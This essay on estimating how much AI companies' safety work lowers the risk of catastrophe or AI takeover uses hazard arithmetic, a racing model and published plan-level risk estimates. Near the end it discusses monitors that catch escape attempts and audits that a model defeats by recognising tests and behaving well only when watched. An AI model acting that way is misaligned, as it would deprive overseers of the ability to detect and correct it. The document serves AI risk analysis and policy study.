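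With an invented effect of 50%, an additional share of 40% and an offset of 30%, the work removes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14%, of the hazard:

| Risk without the work | Hazard without it | Hazard with it | Risk with the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.386 | 1.192 | about 70% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.091 | about 8.7% |

So work that could in principle halve the hazard lowers a 10% risk by only 1.3 percentage points. That is still a large benefit, since 1.3% of eight billion people is more than 100 million.

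Multiplying the hazard by 0.86 is correct only if the starting estimate describes a world without companies' safety work. Most published estimates describe the real world, where companies already have safety teams. If someone estimates the risk at 10% with that work included, dividing the hazard by 0.86 gives a risk of about 11.5% without it, so the work already reduces the risk by about 1.5 percentage points.

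### Choosing the effect

A safeguard can only reduce the hazard from the dangers it addresses. Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Their technical approach concentrates on the first two. Suppose that misuse makes up 20% of the hazard, misalignment 50% and everything else 30%. If a company's work removes 60% of the misuse hazard and 30% of the misalignment hazard, it reduces the total by 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 27%, so the 60% figure alone would overstate its effect.

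Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five dangers in *Against racing to AGI*: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that does what its owner wants, preventive war between countries afraid of losing the race, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one seldom applies to the rest. A perfect alignment method could prevent a misaligned takeover and still leave a dictator with an obedient superintelligence. They also point out that the dangers can recur at later stages of development, so an estimate that ends with the first very capable system may leave out much of the hazard. They count an event as a catastrophe if it causes 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, which is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

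The estimated effect should also allow for the chance that a method fails on more capable systems. The optimist described earlier gave a method that works today a 40% chance of carrying over, and the pessimist gave it 4%. If the method would have an effect of 50% when it carries over and none otherwise, the optimist's expected risk is 0.4 × 69.6% + 0.6 × 75%, or about 72.9%, and the pessimist's is 74.8%.

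### Which input matters most

| Change to the invented inputs | Hazard removed | A risk of 75% becomes | A risk of 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14% | 69.6% | 8.7% |
| Effect of 60% instead of 50% | 16.8% | 68.4% | 8.4% |
| Additional share of 50% instead of 40% | 17.5% | 68.1% | 8.3% |
| Offset of 20% instead of 30% | 16% | 68.8% | 8.5% |
| Effect of 5% instead of 50% | 1.4% | 74.5% | 9.9% |
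| Offset of 120% instead of 30% | −4% | 76.3% | 10.4% |

A change of ten percentage points in the additional share alters the estimate more than the same change in either of the other two numbers, but only because the additional share is the smallest of the three being multiplied. In real disputes the effect probably matters most, because people disagree about it most. The optimist and the pessimist differ tenfold about carry-over alone, and few people would disagree that much about the offset.

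Of the three factors, only the offset can make safety work harmful. A low effect or a low additional share can at worst make it useless. Safety work becomes harmful when the offset exceeds 100%, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model when a better method of containment leads companies to stop pacing and start racing.

Other harmful side effects are added to the hazard after the multiplication. For example, publicity about a company's safety work might help defeat a law, adding 0.02 to the hazard. With the original inputs, the risk that started at 10% then rises to 10.5%, so the work has made things worse overall. The risk that started at 75% still falls to 70.2%, and the side effect makes little difference.

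That comparison is a little unfair to critics who think AI is very dangerous, because they should also expect losing a good law or getting advanced AI sooner to add more risk. If a side effect grows with the starting hazard, it is better to enter it as a fraction of that hazard. A side effect worth 14% of the starting hazard would cancel the benefit at any level of risk. Whether side effects are entered as fractions or fixed amounts, the same acceleration must not be counted in both the offset and the side effects.

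### A model in which companies react

The offset is hard to guess because it depends on how companies respond when their systems become safer. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* offers a way to calculate it. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The companies choose once and can't respond to each other later, unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

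The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the system. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having such a system in use, which adds up month by month. The second term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds up with each gain in capability. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

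A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard of every later system by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Delay therefore lets companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. With most of the figures Gan tries, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the extra months increase it.

Extra safety spending has diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5% to 25% increases spending fivefold but speeds up learning only by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × √5, or about 1.6.

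| Scenario | Safety share | Share spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Three companies race | 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Three companies race | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| One company nearly stops, two race | 5% | 35% for the two | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 5% | 0.06% | about 6% |

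More safety research makes the companies race harder. Each company delays only while another month would remove enough hazard to outweigh what the company loses by waiting. Once safety research has removed much of the hazard, another month of delay removes less, so the companies stop delaying sooner.

The equations imply that if capabilities had kept 50% of computing power, a 25% safety share would have cut the risk to about 46% instead of 53.6%. In terms of hazard, the effect is about 56% and the offset about 20%. The additional share is 100%, because the model applies the extra safety research to everyone. With these three figures, the stepwise calculation also gives 53.6%, apart from rounding.

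Gan also asks what happens if each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge. At an unchanged pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise their capabilities share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk, measured in percentage points of probability. Measured in cumulative hazard, which the stepwise calculation should use, the loss is about 20% to 27%.

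The true offset could be smaller, because the model leaves out revenue from customers. At a safety share of 25%, the companies in the model spend all their remaining computing power on capabilities and leave none for customers. A real company that did this would run out of money. The true offset could also be larger, because only the limit on computing power stops the companies in the model from racing harder.

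### Why the modeled companies race

Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay whenever it removes at least 0.0025 of cumulative hazard. A racing company demands about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The formula for its demand is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, here 3, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. The prize for commercial leadership is a fraction π, here half, of the industry's final value. The last parameter, κ, measures how much a head start helps a company win that prize. It is set to 0.075, which means each month of lead improves a company's odds of beating a rival by about 8%.

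Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the total. The externality adds 0.005, because each company counts only its own third of the loss its speed may cause the industry. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

The extra risk is harder to divide between the contest and the externality, because each amplifies the other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard will take the same risk for a third of the prize. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the extra risk to the contest.

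Risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Someone deciding whether to found a third company would therefore need to expect it to cut the industry's cumulative hazard by about 46% to offset the risk added by its arrival. This calculation assumes that all three companies are equally careful, so it overstates the risk added by a much more careful company, but it gives an idea of how much better such a company would have to be.

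In the model, restraint by one company reduces risk more than the paper's emphasis suggests. If one of the three companies cuts its capabilities research to almost nothing, the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three, and more than doubling the safety share at all three would achieve. Most of the benefit comes from removing one of three equally dangerous projects, though the rivals also slow down somewhat. But the company's chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1%, so its shareholders would strongly object. If the prize were smaller, rivals could also respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

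Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed. Each company would gain as much from hurrying as before, so the accord would not slow the race even if its four layers of controls became law. Audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort, and the fall to 53.6% suggests how far a very large increase could lower it. The model leaves out the monitoring itself, so it can't show whether an auditor would have caught something like the Hugging Face breach.

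### Where the figures come from

A figure like 53.6% is an illustration, not a measurement. Its most important inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. The example has three leading companies, 18 months of development at full speed, and a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, which falls to about 40% under a good system of regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* describes these numbers as an example and expresses high uncertainty about how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment will be.

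Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and uses it to estimate how much researchers learn each month. That estimate therefore comes from a judgment about regulation, not from evidence about safety research. If researchers learned a quarter less each month, the risk with companies racing would be 89%, and if they learned twice as much, it would be 44%.

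The paper also chooses κ so that the companies race at the assumed 50%. Impatience and the externality can't explain a race that fast when the hazard is so high, so the contest has to account for the rest. The contest's large share is therefore largely a result of the assumed speed. The common rule's 6% needs similar caution because it depends on stretching development from 18 months to 69. With a delay of at most a year, the figure is 47%, which is not far below what racing companies reach with a 25% safety share.

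A lower starting risk changes the picture:

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing company's demand, as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| How much of the gap closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| How much it closes if the externality has already gone | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

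In the 25% case, the common rule prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, and the externality explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does. Compared with sharing out the prize, making companies pay for the harm they risk to others therefore looks more useful than it does in the 75% case. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the externality alone would make companies race harder than assumed. Someone who starts from 10% can still use the stepwise calculation, but the model's shares don't apply.

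### Estimates that depend on how hard companies try

A forecaster can also directly estimate how likely a catastrophe is if developers try hard, a little or hardly at all, instead of estimating effects and offsets. Greenblatt (2025) did this for five levels of effort in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In Plan A, international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a mostly unwilling company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody tries. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

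The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 with Greenblatt among its six authors, uses similar plans. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the estimates of another author, Eli Lifland, for the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Turned into risks and hazards, they are:

| Plan | Risk of takeover | Cumulative hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D: companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of resources on safety | 75% | 1.39 |
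| C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | 60% | 0.92 |
| C+: US regulation also buys time | 55% | 0.80 |
| B: the US sabotages China's program and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 0.69 |
| A: countries agree on a verified slowdown | 28% | 0.33 |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and the authors' estimates differ widely. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 45% under Plan D and roughly 20% under Plan C, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at 90% under Plan D and roughly 70% under Plan C.

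Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's estimates are closer in terms of hazard than they look. Moving from Plan D to Plan C removes about 63% of the hazard by Greenblatt's figures and about 48% by Kokotajlo's. Two people can therefore roughly agree on how much it would help if the leading company tried harder, even if they disagree widely about whether humanity will survive. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two plans come from different parts of the project.

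Greenblatt's figures suggest that a small safety team can substantially reduce risk. The estimated risk is 75% under Plan E and, in a later estimate, 45% under Plan D, which corresponds to about 57% less hazard. The main difference between the plans is that Plan D includes a modest safety effort inside a company that mostly wants to race. Both estimates are one person's judgment, made at different times, and Greenblatt's organization, Redwood Research, develops methods that such a team would use. Still, the estimates help explain why someone who thinks companies are behaving badly might want good people to work on safety there.

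These estimates are easy to apply to a decision that shifts probability from one plan to another. If pressure from employees made Plan C ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely, the total risk would fall by 1.5 points (0.1 × 15) on Lifland's figures and by 2.5 points on Greenblatt's.

They are much less useful for judging a safety team's research, because each plan combines many things. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says Plan C assumes that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and that its executives are willing to slow down for several months. The gap between Plans C and D therefore includes the benefit of the lead, the delay and the executives' good sense. Even so, the roadmap describes a takeover as arguably the most likely result of Plan C, and it predicts that companies will do something less reasonable than that plan.

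Estimates for the same plan can also differ because they describe different events. *AI 2040* puts the risk of takeover under Plan A at 19% to 30%. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, also from July 2026, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the same plan. The difference between these two figures does not measure the effect of anything.

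### Common errors

A risk estimate should treat the amount of safety work separately from its effect on risk. In the AI 2040 estimates, Plan A uses 200,000 times as much computing power for safety as Plan D, but Lifland's hazard is lower by a factor of only about four. Percentages of computing power used for safety are also comparable only if they are shares of the same total. Anthropic's 6% was a share of its research and development computing power. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that research takes about half of all computing power at leading companies. If that is true of Anthropic, its 6% is about 3% of the total, which is less than the 5% in Gan's model.

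Some safety spending also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. In its projection, companies must use 25% of their computing power for safety and may use 5% for capabilities, and it assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as the 5% does. It proposes making companies publish nearly all the results and code produced with their safety computing power, so that a company that secretly used it for capabilities would be helping its competitors.

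Another error is to count one safeguard more than once. An estimate might count a monitor that catches a model trying to escape as a security measure, as an alignment measure and as a reason for a low starting risk. Adding up the effects of separate safeguards also overstates the protection when they stop some of the same escape attempts. If two safeguards each stop half of all attempts, together they stop 75% when they work independently, but only 50% when they catch the same ones.

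Treating failures as independent can be the most dangerous error, because it makes several mediocre safeguards look almost perfect in combination. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog calls for auditing a system at several points during training, using many methods in parallel, and rewinding the training if the audits find signs of misalignment. Suppose that three such audits each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model recognizes every audit and behaves well in all of them, and that otherwise each audit independently misses it 11% of the time. Each audit still misses it about 20% of the time, but all three miss it about 10% of the time. This kind of shared failure is plausible, because frontier models already recognize some tests.

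The stepwise calculation can go wrong in a similar way, because using a single value of H assumes that each month's risk is independent of the others. Much of the uncertainty about AI is about how hard alignment is, which doesn't change from month to month. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and the hazard is zero, and a 50% chance that it is hard and the hazard is 3. The overall risk is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3)), or 47.5%. If safety work halves the hazard in the hard case, the risk falls to 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1.5)), or about 39%. Converting 47.5% to a single hazard and halving that would give about 28%. When the difficulty of alignment is uncertain, it is therefore more accurate to calculate the risk separately for each possibility and then average the probabilities.
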